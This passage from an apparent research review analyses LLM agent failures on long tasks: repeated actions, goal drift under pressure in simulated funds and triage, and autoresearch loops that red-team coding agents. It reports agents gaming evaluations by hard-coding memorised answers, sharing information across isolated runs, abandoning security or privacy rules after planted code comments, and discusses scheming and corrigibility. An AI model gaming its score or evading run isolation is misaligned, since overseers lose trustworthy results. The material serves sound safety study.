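| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

The preferred and rejected actions in each training pair both matter. Training Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions left repeated actions in 37.7 percent of runs. Training it on pairs that matched the rejected action with a random one from the same history left them in 41.9 percent.

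The loss depends only on the gap between the two actions, so both can become less likely. In the training logs, the average log-probability of the preferred action fell from −44.0 to −51.1, while that of the repeated action fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The training therefore worked mainly by suppressing repeats. At 250 points where an agent had repeated itself, the trained Qwen3-8B chose the recorded alternative no more often than the untrained model did. The share of cases in which it ended the task rose from 3.6 to 24.0 percent.

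An agent can easily avoid repeats by doing less. Chen and colleagues show that if every action has at least a probability δ of being a repeat, an agent that averages no more than ε repeats can average at most ε/δ actions. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is half an action. To do more work without more repeats, the agent must get better at telling old actions from new ones.

The share of repeated steps among DeLoop's agents between steps 5 and 9 fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent, counting only runs that lasted that long. Stopping early also did little to lower the success rate. On the 164 tasks where the trained 8B model answered within four steps on average, it succeeded in 30.1 percent of runs, the same as the untrained model did with 13 steps.

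A version with extra training pairs from other environments reduced the share of AppWorld runs with repeats from 73.7 to 40.9 percent, but the share of tasks solved also fell, from 7.0 to 5.8 percent.

### Hidden rules and wasted steps

Some tasks require an agent to work out unknown rules by experiment, which is closer to what an attacker does. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on three such tasks. The agents had to discover what five symbols do on a grid, which rules transform a sequence of letters, and how an alien organism inherits its traits. They had a context window of 128,000 tokens and could take notes.

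Giving GLM-4.5 more steps did not reliably help. On the grid, its score rose to 7.3 out of 100 with 125 steps and fell to 6.6 with 150. On the genetics task, it did best with 25 steps, the smallest budget. It did better when the program cleared the transcript near the context limit and had the model reread its notes.

Luo and colleagues attribute many failures to what they call in-context locking, in which an agent sticks to its early assumptions and habits. As evidence, they report that GLM-4.5's token-level entropy fell during a run, then rose slightly near the end. This is weak evidence for locking, because entropy would also fall if the agent had good reasons to become more confident or if later tool calls followed a familiar format. Token-level entropy is also a poor guide to variety of strategy, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers showed.

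Another of their experiments varied the number of hidden rules on the grid, let the agent explore for as long as it chose, and scored it on the share of rules it found. The score fell from 34.4 percent with one rule to 5.6 percent with five, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the longer task. But the agent found an average of 0.34 rules per run when there was one to find and 0.28 when there were two, three, four or five. It found so few rules at every length that the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of long tasks.

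*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 15 models in four environments. In one, the agent must switch on a set of lights, each of which responds only when certain others are on or off. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 44 percent of runs and people in 82 percent. Most models' success rates levelled off well before the 200-step limit, and some weak models did no better than random choice.

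Xu and colleagues also measured how much of each run consisted of immediately repeating an action in the same state without progress. Models that did this more succeeded less often. But an agent can evidently fail a long run without repeating itself exactly, since the researchers found such repetition in only 13 of the 47 failed Gemini runs they read. Poor exploration affected 38 of those runs and memory problems 27, with some runs counted more than once.

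### Penalising what the agent has already seen

A designer could reward an agent for each new observation, much as Hong and colleagues rewarded their attacker for new prompts, but this can pull the agent away from its task. Suppose an agent receives 1 for completing the task and 1/40 for each new observation, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. An agent that finishes in eight steps, each with a new observation, receives 1.2 in total. An agent that makes a new observation at all 50 steps but never finishes receives 1.25.

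*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving no reward for a new observation and subtracting 1/40 for one that has already appeared in the run. In the example, the agent that finishes now earns 1 and the one that wanders earns 0. The penalty still favours informative actions, but exploration alone earns no reward.

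Dupty and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, with and without the penalty. After 100 training steps, the agent trained with the penalty completed 57.8 percent of tasks, compared with 39.1 percent for the agent trained without it. Repeated observations made up 37.0 percent of the first agent's steps and 59.3 percent of the second's. The two runs had the same settings and random seed, but there was only one run of each. The model is also very small, and Dupty and colleagues note that larger ones may have fewer of these problems to begin with.

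### Forgetting, imitation or weak inference

The best evidence for forgetting comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues edited the agent's history. The untrained Qwen3-8B chose its latest completed call again 3.3 percent of the time when the record of that call was present, and 48.8 percent of the time when they deleted the record.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though. Of the runs with summaries, 32.1 percent repeated only calls that a summary had replaced, but another 25.2 percent repeated a call that was still in the context word for word. The rate was similar, at 29.0 percent, for agents with full transcripts. Agents seem to repeat some calls even when the originals are still in context, and summaries seem to add more repeats by making agents forget.

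A small chance of ignoring the record at each step would be enough to produce this tendency. At 3.3 percent per step, an agent has a one-in-three chance of at least one repeat in 12 steps, about the length of an average run with the full transcript. The record also seems to lose influence as more history follows it.

The deletion experiment is evidence against the simplest form of imitation. If agents copied whatever they saw, they would repeat an action more often when its record was visible, but they repeated it much less often. They might still imitate the general pattern of their earlier actions, which would fit the finding that near-duplicate calls made up 46.7 percent of actions with the full transcript and 34.3 percent with summaries. But near-duplicate calls were more common in successful runs, so many were probably sensible tests of similar cases.

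Xu and colleagues found another sign that a long transcript can hurt an agent's performance. When agents had to repair a software project, Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded 76.7 percent of the time with the last 100 turns of history and 65.8 percent with the last 200. A weaker model showed the same pattern, and both did worse with 50 turns than with 100. The size of the effect is uncertain. Runs end after 120 steps, so if a turn is one step, limits of 150 and 200 turns both keep the full history. Gemini's results for those two limits still differed by four percentage points. The decline with longer histories could also come from difficulty finding the relevant entry rather than from imitation.

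Weak inference from failure has stronger support. When Xu and colleagues told the models the hidden rules of the lights, the leading ones solved every task. They could plan and carry out a solution, so the hard part was discovering the rules. In a typical mistake, light 3 needs light 2 on and light 1 off, but the agent concludes from one success that only light 2 matters. An agent with such a wrong theory can remember every failure and still not know what to try next. (The test was somewhat harsh, because the agents could see their past actions and results but not their past reasoning, so they had to rebuild their theories at every step.)

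DeLoop and the penalty for old observations show that training affects how often agents repeat themselves, but the success of a remedy doesn't establish the original cause. In Dupty and colleagues' comparison, training on task success alone also reduced repeated observations, from about 70 percent of steps early on to 57 percent by the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning was slowly correcting the problem there, whereas in Tava's experiments it created one.

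### What may carry over to attackers

Forgetting probably carries over most directly to attackers, because an attacker's summary can omit a failed attempt as easily as any other agent's can. Wallace and colleagues' comparison with independent attempts showed that a usable history helps an attacker.

However, exact repeats are a poor measure of how repetitive an attacker is. An attacker can reword the same strategy, and a target that is itself a language model can refuse in different words each time, so DeLoop's detector might find no repeats even in a run that had collapsed completely. Repeating an attack can also be worthwhile when the target's replies vary at random, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed with plain requests. And if the defender is also learning, an attack that failed in round 10 may work in round 200.

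The penalty for old observations would have a similar problem. Dupty and colleagues argue that their agent can avoid it only by reaching a different state, since the agent controls its actions but not the text it gets back. An attacker has much more control over that text. It could avoid the penalty by asking about a new subject each time, because each new refusal would count as a new observation. If the target always refused in the same words, the attacker would be penalized for every failure after the first, however original the attack.

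None of these studies tested an attacker. A useful experiment would run the same attacker under four conditions, giving it a full transcript, a truncated history, a summary or a list of failed strategies, and compare how many different strategies succeeded in each. Every condition should allow the same number of attempts, because DeLoop's smallest model made fewer repeats partly by stopping sooner, and an attacker that stops early may leave most of the target's weaknesses untested.

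## Objective drift in a simulated trading fund

The puzzle-solving agents got stuck even though they had no competing goal. Objective drift is easier to measure when an agent has a second goal it could follow instead. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, May 2025) describes a test of this kind, in which an agent runs a simulated investment fund. The agent is given one goal, either maximising profit or minimising emissions, while its surroundings push it towards the other. All four models tested drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) reports that newer models hardly drifted under the same kind of pressure, but that many did after taking over from an agent that had already drifted.

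### A fund with two incompatible goals

The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional hedge fund called Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of its context, gives it one goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each quarter, which is one time step, the agent receives new money, some news and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It uses tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell stocks. Low-emission stocks are typically forecast to grow less than 2 percent a quarter and high-emission stocks 8 percent or more, so the agent generally has to choose between low emissions and high growth.

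In the pressure setting, clients and employees write to complain about the fund's strategy, and news articles praise competitors that follow the other goal. Employees also send technical questions as a distraction. If the agent starts to drift, articles praising the change appear. None of these messages contains an instruction to adopt a different goal. The fund's management occasionally writes, but only to announce that no investments are available that quarter.

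In another setting, the agent has the temporary goal of maximising profit until the fund reaches $5 billion in assets. It must then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The simulation fixes in advance when the fund will reach the threshold, after 2 to 64 steps, but the agent has to check the total itself and notice when to switch. Arike and colleagues wanted to detect early signs of intrinsification, in which an AI system adopts a means to its goal, such as making money, as a goal in its own right. They also ran a version that combined the temporary goal with pressure.

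The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Each did 20 runs per setting with different random seeds.

### Buying the wrong stocks and failing to sell them

Drift through action compares a test run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no temporary goal:

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\;\phi_b-\phi_e)$$

Here φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into stocks that fit its assigned goal, in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If that share was 80 percent in the baseline run and 60 percent in the test run, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Idle money counts as drift because the simulation keeps reminding the agent to invest most of its money.

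Drift through inaction applies only after a temporary goal, when the agent holds a portfolio full of the wrong stocks:

$$GD_{\text{inaction}}=\max(0,\;\psi_e-\psi_b)$$

where ψ is the share of the final portfolio that is still in those stocks. If the test run ends with 35 percent in high-emission stocks and the baseline run with 5 percent, the score is 0.3. An agent that buys only the right stocks but never sells the wrong ones can score zero for action and still score high for inaction.

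Both scores replace negative differences with zero before averaging over runs, so chance alone can produce a positive score, and very small scores mean little. If half the runs invest 10 percentage points more than their baselines in the right stocks and half invest 10 points less, the average score is 0.05, even though the average investment hasn't changed.

### How the wording of the goal changed the result

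Arike and colleagues first applied pressure alone, for 30 steps. With a system prompt that only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit ended with action scores between 0.51 and 0.93. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9, abandoning profit almost completely, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37.

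When a stronger prompt told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other one, drift under pressure nearly disappeared. The models could evidently withstand the emails, but the plain prompt had left them to decide how much the complaints should count. A human manager told only to maximise profit might also wonder what to do about clients threatening to leave.

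The high scores for the plain prompt may also be somewhat inflated, because all the baseline runs used the stronger prompt. The scores therefore include any difference the wording would have made without pressure.

The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. An email explaining that a pension fund needed better returns for its retirees worked better than a blunt demand for profit. This suggests that the agents were partly following values from their training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) later tested this idea more directly.

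### After the temporary goal

The stronger prompt did not reliably prevent drift when the agent first had to pursue profit and then switch to an emissions goal. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not drift through action in any of 240 runs, and it showed only minimal drift through inaction in the hardest setting, after 64 steps and about 86,000 tokens.

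Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku without pressure kept buying almost only the right stocks, but it sold fewer of the wrong ones after longer temporary phases. Arike and colleagues compare this to how people treat actions and omissions differently. A simpler explanation is that every quarter's message lists stocks to buy but doesn't prompt the agent to sell.

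The 20 runs for each model are weaker evidence on the length of the phase than 20 independent runs would be. Each model produced one recording of the temporary phase, and all 20 runs continued from it, so an odd remark in that recording could affect every run. The researchers also resampled the phase if the agent had put less than 95 percent of its portfolio into high-profit stocks, so that it would have something to sell.

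At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. The answers mostly matched its behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always named the assigned goal. In the combined setting, GPT-4o mini usually named something else, often profit. Without pressure, models whose stated goal had drifted nearly always described a blend of the two goals.

### Context length or imitation

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the system prompt and the current decision. It also fills the context with more examples of the agent pursuing profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message that repeated a single token until it was equally long, then applied pressure. Drift was much lower than after a real phase and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score. Distance from the instructions therefore seems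 to explain little of the drift. (Models may find a repeated token easy to ignore, so the test doesn't show that 39,000 tokens of relevant text would be harmless.)

They then restored the original user messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with a sentence of random characters. An agent that copied its history would produce more nonsense and receive the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models that had drifted most in the real setting also tended to drift most here. With only four models, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. Copying nonsense is also quite different from pursuing profit. The experiment shows that repeated examples can make an agent depart from its instructions, but not that the agent has adopted another goal.

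Imitation would explain why the stronger prompt worked under pressure but not after a temporary goal. An agent under pressure can keep pursuing its assigned goal by repeating its early decisions, but an agent coming off a temporary goal has to do the opposite of nearly everything in its history.

In a final test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued each other's recordings. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude's, and Claude bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and Claude still drifted far less than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

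### Inherited drift

Menon and colleagues made this kind of handover their main experiment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons at length before acting. They ran each trading experiment with 10 seeds and measured drift at step t as

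$$GD_t=\frac12-\frac12\cdot\frac{S_t-M_t}{T_t}$$

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in the other stocks and T the total. With 80 percent in the right stocks and 20 percent in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. This score describes the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. It also doesn't subtract a baseline, so its values aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

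Under the original pressure, with profit as the goal, every newer model showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, did drift. The test was fairly easy for the newer models because the researchers left out the distracting questions and used a prompt even more explicit than the strong prompt from 2025, which had already nearly eliminated this kind of drift.

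They then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps. The goal in the system prompt was still profit. The table also shows the results after a 32-step temporary goal and after the goal was reversed.

| Model | Takes over a drifted run | After its own temporary goal | Takes over after GPT-4o mini's temporary goal | Goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
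| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Low drift | Recovers | Adopts new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Low drift | Recovers incompletely | Adopts new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Recovers inconsistently | Low drift | Recovers incompletely | Adopts new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Low drift | Recovers incompletely | Adopts new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Recovers inconsistently | Clear drift | Recovers incompletely | Usually adopts new goal |
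| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Recovers inconsistently | Clear drift | Recovers incompletely | Keeps old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Clear drift | Recovers incompletely | Keeps old goal |

The ranking of the models is uncertain because every takeover under pressure began from the same GPT-4o mini transcript and most models varied a lot between runs. More importantly, a model's behaviour from a clean start did not predict its behaviour when it took over a transcript that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model showed no drift from a clean start, but they continued GPT-4o mini's drift after taking over.

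Giving the system prompt priority over other text may help the GPT models resist inherited drift, but it can't explain the overall pattern across models. Menon and colleagues tested for this priority by following the system prompt with a user message that asked for the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B ranked third at keeping to it, even though it readily inherits drift, while the standard Claude model and both Gemini models mostly followed the user.

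### Naming the right goal without acting on it

In these goal-switching runs, the agent first had to minimise emissions and then maximise profit. The newer models consistently noticed when the temporary emissions phase was over, and most could name the right goal even after taking over from GPT-4o mini. In the long takeover runs, the newer models put each quarter's new money into high-profit stocks but didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held. Arike and colleagues found the same drift through inaction in older models.

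Old holdings can dominate the drift score. Suppose an agent inherits $100 million in the wrong stocks and receives $10 million each quarter. If it invests all the new money correctly for ten quarters but sells nothing, its score falls only from 1 to 0.5, ignoring growth. An agent can therefore score 0.5 without making a single wrong purchase.

In one transcript, for example, Qwen3-235B stated that profit was now its sole objective and identified two slow-growing stocks as prime candidates for sale. It then kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered it to sell, although the system prompt told it to use its entire budget, including earlier investments.

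*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (August 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the agent's later context. In binding drift, the context contains both the goal and the things it concerns, but the agent no longer connects them. Qwen3-235B's behavior doesn't fit either description well, since the model named the goal and identified which stocks to sell. It seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do.

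GPT-5-mini struggled after a takeover when the prompt left out the sentence about earlier investments, but followed the goal consistently with it. The sentence made little difference for most other models, so ambiguous instructions can explain only part of the drift.

These cases make agents harder to monitor. Asking the 2024 models about their goals would have revealed most of their drift, but asking several of the newer models would not have.

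### A reversed goal and an emergency room

In the goal-reversal test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and let it continue for 10 steps. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept buying high-growth stocks. In one run, the thinking version identified the conflict between its holdings and its instructions and decided to sell all its holdings at once.

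Menon and colleagues designed this test because earlier work suggested that models may recognise and favour their own writing. They didn't test the same goal reversal after a transcript written by another model, so the result can't show whether authorship matters. The agents that kept the old goal may simply have followed the pattern in the transcript.

The same researchers built a second environment, a hospital emergency room in which the agent orders the queue. Its assigned rule is to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. Reports of patients dying, complaints about waiting times and threats of bad publicity put pressure on the agent to treat the sickest first instead. Drift is the fraction of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs. If the queue alternates between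 the groups, starting with an insured patient, one pair is in the wrong order and the score is 0.25.

Most of the newer models kept to the rule over 45 steps of pressure. The exceptions were the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inherited drift was much weaker than in the trading fund. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. When they took over after a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model failed to recover.

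Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is easier than trading. The agent can also reorder the whole queue at once, and patients leave when a doctor sees them, so past mistakes don't linger as unsold stocks do. With only five runs per experiment, the differences between individual models are uncertain, but the contrast between the two tasks shows that a drift score depends heavily on how easily an agent can undo earlier actions in the environment.

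### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, a paper from October 2025, argue that drift in conversations doesn't build up indefinitely but settles at a stable level. They measured it as a KL divergence:

$$D_t=\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

Here q denotes the tested model's next-token probabilities, and p denotes those of GPT-4.1, the reference for behaviour that stays on the goal. In one task, the tested model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while a user asked for an increasingly casual style. In another, it played a customer with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard. The tested models were Qwen2 7B and two versions of Llama 3.1, and the conversations lasted about eight to ten turns.

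The divergence went up and down but didn't keep growing. To estimate where it would settle, the researchers fitted a line to the changes between turns:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t,\qquad D^*=-\frac{a}{b}$$

The expected change is zero at D\*. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D\* was 20.4. Because b is negative, values above D\* tend to fall and values below it tend to rise, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force.

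But b would also be negative without any such force. If every turn's divergence were an independent random number with the same average, b would be about −1, because a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. The estimate for the larger Llama model was −1.05. The data are compatible with a stable level, but that level may have been there from the first turn, since two models assign different probabilities to words even when both are doing exactly what the user wants.

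Dongre and colleagues also reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7. In the customer task, the reminders reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, and an AI judge's average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The effect on the estimated stable levels was less consistent than the paper claims. Reminders lowered the level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

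The smaller model's value of b with reminders, −2.44, is also a problem because it would make the level unstable. Under the fitted equation, each deviation from the level would be followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. Eight turns provide only seven changes, which is probably too few for a reliable fit.

Short conversations also can't rule out slower drift over 30 or 60 steps. The trading fund results suggest that an agent may have more than one stable pattern of behavior. Newer models kept to their goal when they started with a clean history, but some that started with a drifted history never returned to it. In the reversal test, agents almost always followed one goal completely rather than mixing the two. If past decisions serve as examples, a consistent history could keep an agent following a goal whether or not it is the assigned one.

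### Reminders and supervisors in 2026

Developers already use reminders in working agents. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (March 2026) describes short messages that appear just before a decision where the agent tends to go wrong, instead of repeating the whole system prompt. The developers saw agents comply noticeably better when the reminders arrived as user messages instead of system messages. The paper attributes this to the system prompt's position at the start of a long conversation, but the repeated-token experiment does not support that explanation.

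*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, June 2026) was a larger test in which 18 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, traded in a simulated market for 200 days. Each agent had a cautious, balanced or aggressive mandate. Some agents received the mandate only in the system prompt, while others also saw it every day.

When prices were flat, repeating the mandate moved cautious agents closer to their target of holding only cash in 17 of the 18 models. It moved aggressive agents further from their target of 20 percent cash in 16 of the 18. Telling an agent to trade decisively when nothing is worth trading evidently makes it trade too much. A reminder reinforces whatever the instruction emphasises, which may not be what its author wanted.

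The study by Safder and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of emphasizing the mandate than about drift over time. They describe the problem as a mandate that loses influence as context accumulates, but they also describe the agent without reminders as stateless. It sees only its system prompt and the current market data at each step, so it has no growing context in which to lose its mandate. During a simulated crash, the gap between the agents with and without reminders grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of the run to the last. However, the measure was the largest loss so far, which can only increase, so a constant difference in caution could produce a growing gap.

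Another approach is to intervene only when an agent goes off course. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model trained to supervise another as it searched for answers to questions. The supervisor stepped in about once per task and raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100. An untrained supervisor added only 1.8 points, and it worsened the results of a team of five agents. The training rewarded correct answers, and the supervisor was a newer model than the agent it watched, so some of the improvement may have come from good advice rather than correcting drift. The paper also defines drift broadly, to include an agent that keeps searching a topic after finding what it needs.

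Agents can also abandon a task without a competing goal. In *Push Your Agent* (May 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items from software projects. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100. These models are newer than the ones in the trading fund, so an agent that resists persuasive emails may still fail to finish a long job.

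### From a pressured manager to an attacker

In the trading fund, the agent is under pressure from others, whereas nobody is trying to persuade an attacker to give up. An attacker may drift from its objective because the target keeps refusing, or because easier requests earn a better score. The trading agent receives no score, and its weights don't change during a run. Because of these differences, its rate of drift is not evidence of how often an attacker would drift.

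The effect of a bad history is more likely to carry over to attackers. An attacker that has spent a hundred rounds on a milder version of its objective has a context full of examples of pursuing that version. Replacing the attacker with a stronger model may not help if the new model reads the same transcript. Starting a fresh context with the original objective and a checked list of findings might work better, but none of these studies tested that on an attacker.

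### Steadfast in what?

An agent that keeps to its goal under pressure is more useful if the goal is good and more dangerous if it is bad. Arike and colleagues point out that scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share, becomes much riskier if the model can keep such a goal for a long time. Menon and colleagues add that drift currently limits this danger. They worry that agents that don't drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct them or change their goals.

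In the trading fund, though, resistance to pressure and openness to correction went together. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini ignored the emails, recovered from another model's drift under pressure, and adopted the new goal when the system prompt changed. Qwen3-235B did poorly both at recovering from drift and at adopting the new goal, because it continued the behaviour in its transcript. An agent that always gives priority to its current instructions can both resist pressure and accept correction.

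That is only partly reassuring, because all the goals in these experiments came from a prompt. Arike and colleagues didn't study goals that a model acquires in training, but they recommend doing so in future work. A scheming model might pass both tests because following the prompt served its own goals.

Whether an agent should follow its instructions also depends on how good they are. In the emergency room, an agent with a perfect score leaves a critically ill patient waiting behind an insured patient with a minor complaint, and most people would probably prefer the agent that drifts from its instructions.

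Saebo and colleagues found this kind of drift in coding agents in March 2026. They gave agents 12 programming tasks and a rule that favoured one value over another, then placed comments in the code that argued against the rule. When the rule put speed ahead of security checks, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in every run by the ninth task, but the model drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry in two of the three pairs of values tested. More worryingly, Grok Code Fast 1 abandoned a privacy rule after comments argued that complete user data would be more useful.

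Drift towards security or privacy can protect people from a harmful instruction. But anyone who can add comments to the code can exploit this drift, for example by inventing a security problem to stop an agent from following a legitimate instruction.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review from August, finds no accepted criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives. The simulated trading fund is designed to avoid this ambiguity: the two goals are incompatible, and the people who complain have no authority over the agent. A human manager who received such complaints would probably ask the fund's management whether the goal still stood. The simulated agent has no tool to ask, and if it held back its money while it waited for an answer, Arike and colleagues' score would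 count that as drift.

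## Agents that research attacks: memory, audits and gaming the judge

In the trading fund, agents that took over a drifted transcript often continued its mistakes. Attackers built as research agents keep much of their history outside the transcript, in files of hypotheses, results and lessons. These files survive when the context window fills up, so a new round can begin with a clean context. But the files can preserve bad habits as easily as good findings. A long search also gives an agent many chances to discover flaws in its judge.

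### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets a coding agent run experiments by itself. The agent gets instructions in plain language, a file it may edit and an evaluation script it may not edit. It proposes a change, runs an experiment and records the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and undoes it otherwise. The loop can run unattended for hundreds of experiments.

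Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, used such a loop for a harmless task, identifying the Quran verses in an automatic transcript of a recitation. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to an hour or 30 experiments. Codex's average error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's (0.007 versus 0.078). But its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed in directly, many of them memorised answers to particular recordings. The evaluation script made this easy by printing the correct answer after every miss. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, by which time Claude Code had stopped. It gained the rest of its lead in later experiments, as it added special cases for its remaining errors.

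The researchers then kept 107 recordings for a held-out test, stopped printing the answers, told the agents about the held-out recordings and isolated the runs from one another. Codex's new programs contained no memorised answers. Because all four changes came at once, the experiment can't show which mattered. Codex's programs identified and split held-out recitations slightly better than Claude Code's, so an agent that games a score may still be good at the real task.

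The isolation was necessary because agents had found ways to share information between runs. One Codex run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version history, and Claude Code twice saved advice for "future runs". (Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the affected run, and no later run read the advice.)

### Agent Hacks Agents

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoresearch loop that looks for weaknesses in Claude Code and Codex. The system, AHA, tested both agents with three different underlying models on three benchmarks, for a total of 18 settings. It stores explanations as well as attacks. Each explanation includes the mechanism that makes an attack work, the condition it depends on and an observation that would refute the explanation.

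One agent leads the search. In each round it chooses a test case, and then:

1. A second agent writes down a hypothesis, a prediction and the observation that would refute the hypothesis.
2. A third agent designs an attack to test that hypothesis, which it may not change.
3. The system runs the attack in a fresh sandbox, and the benchmark's judge decides whether it succeeded.
4. A fourth agent compares what happened with the hypothesis and labels it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

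Suppose the agent testing the faulty calculator proposes that the calculator rounds every quotient involving a negative number to a whole number. It predicts that −9 ÷ 4 will give −2 and says that any decimal would refute the hypothesis. If the calculator displays −2, the hypothesis is confirmed. If it displays −2.5, the attempt still succeeds because the judge records an error, but the hypothesis fails. Without a recorded prediction, the agent could easily have changed its explanation to fit the result.

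A single confirmation is not enough for AHA to keep an explanation. With c confirmations and f refutations, it requires

$$c\ge 3\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c+1}{c+f+2}\ge 0.6$$

and at least one confirmation must come from an attack that succeeded. Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, which passes. Three confirmations and two refutations give 4/7, or 0.57, which doesn't. Inconclusive tests count for neither side.

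AHA also records failed ideas, and across the 18 settings it listed 269 of them, along with the 117 explanations it accepted. To keep the search from repeating itself, the lead agent cycles through different kinds of work, such as exploring a new mechanism, developing one that has succeeded and trying an accepted one on a new category. When the task is to explore, the agent that writes the hypothesis sees how many explanations exist and which categories have already had a success, but not the explanations themselves. Mao and colleagues warn that reading too much of the record ties the agent to old ideas.

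### A critic with a fresh context

After every ten rounds, a critic reads the latest ten reports, the stored explanations and its own earlier reviews. It designs no attacks and can't edit the stored explanations. It checks four things:

- whether the search has combined explanations to break harder targets;
- whether attacks reuse a template with a few words swapped, or succeed only by exploiting how the judge reads them;
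- whether the search has neglected any categories;
- whether recent hypotheses have become too vague to refute.

The critic then writes a recommendation for the next ten rounds. According to the critic's instructions, the agent that designs the attacks has no incentive to notice its own drift.

A clean context should help the critic notice habits the other agents have developed, but all the research agents run on the same model, so they may share blind spots. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats an agent's judgment of its own progress as a score the agent can game. AHA reduces this risk by using a separate model or a program as the judge, but the same model that writes a hypothesis also decides whether the attack confirmed it.

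The critic also works from reports instead of full records. Reading more might not help much, because gaming can take up very little of a run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) analyses 169 long machine-learning research runs by agents. The median run had 264 commands, one of which gamed the task. An auditor who read ten of those commands at random would have about a 4 percent chance of seeing it.

### Removing the critic

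Mao and colleagues tested each of AHA's checks by removing it. After a search, they froze the accepted explanations. For each held-out case, they then had a model choose one explanation and write a single attack without feedback.

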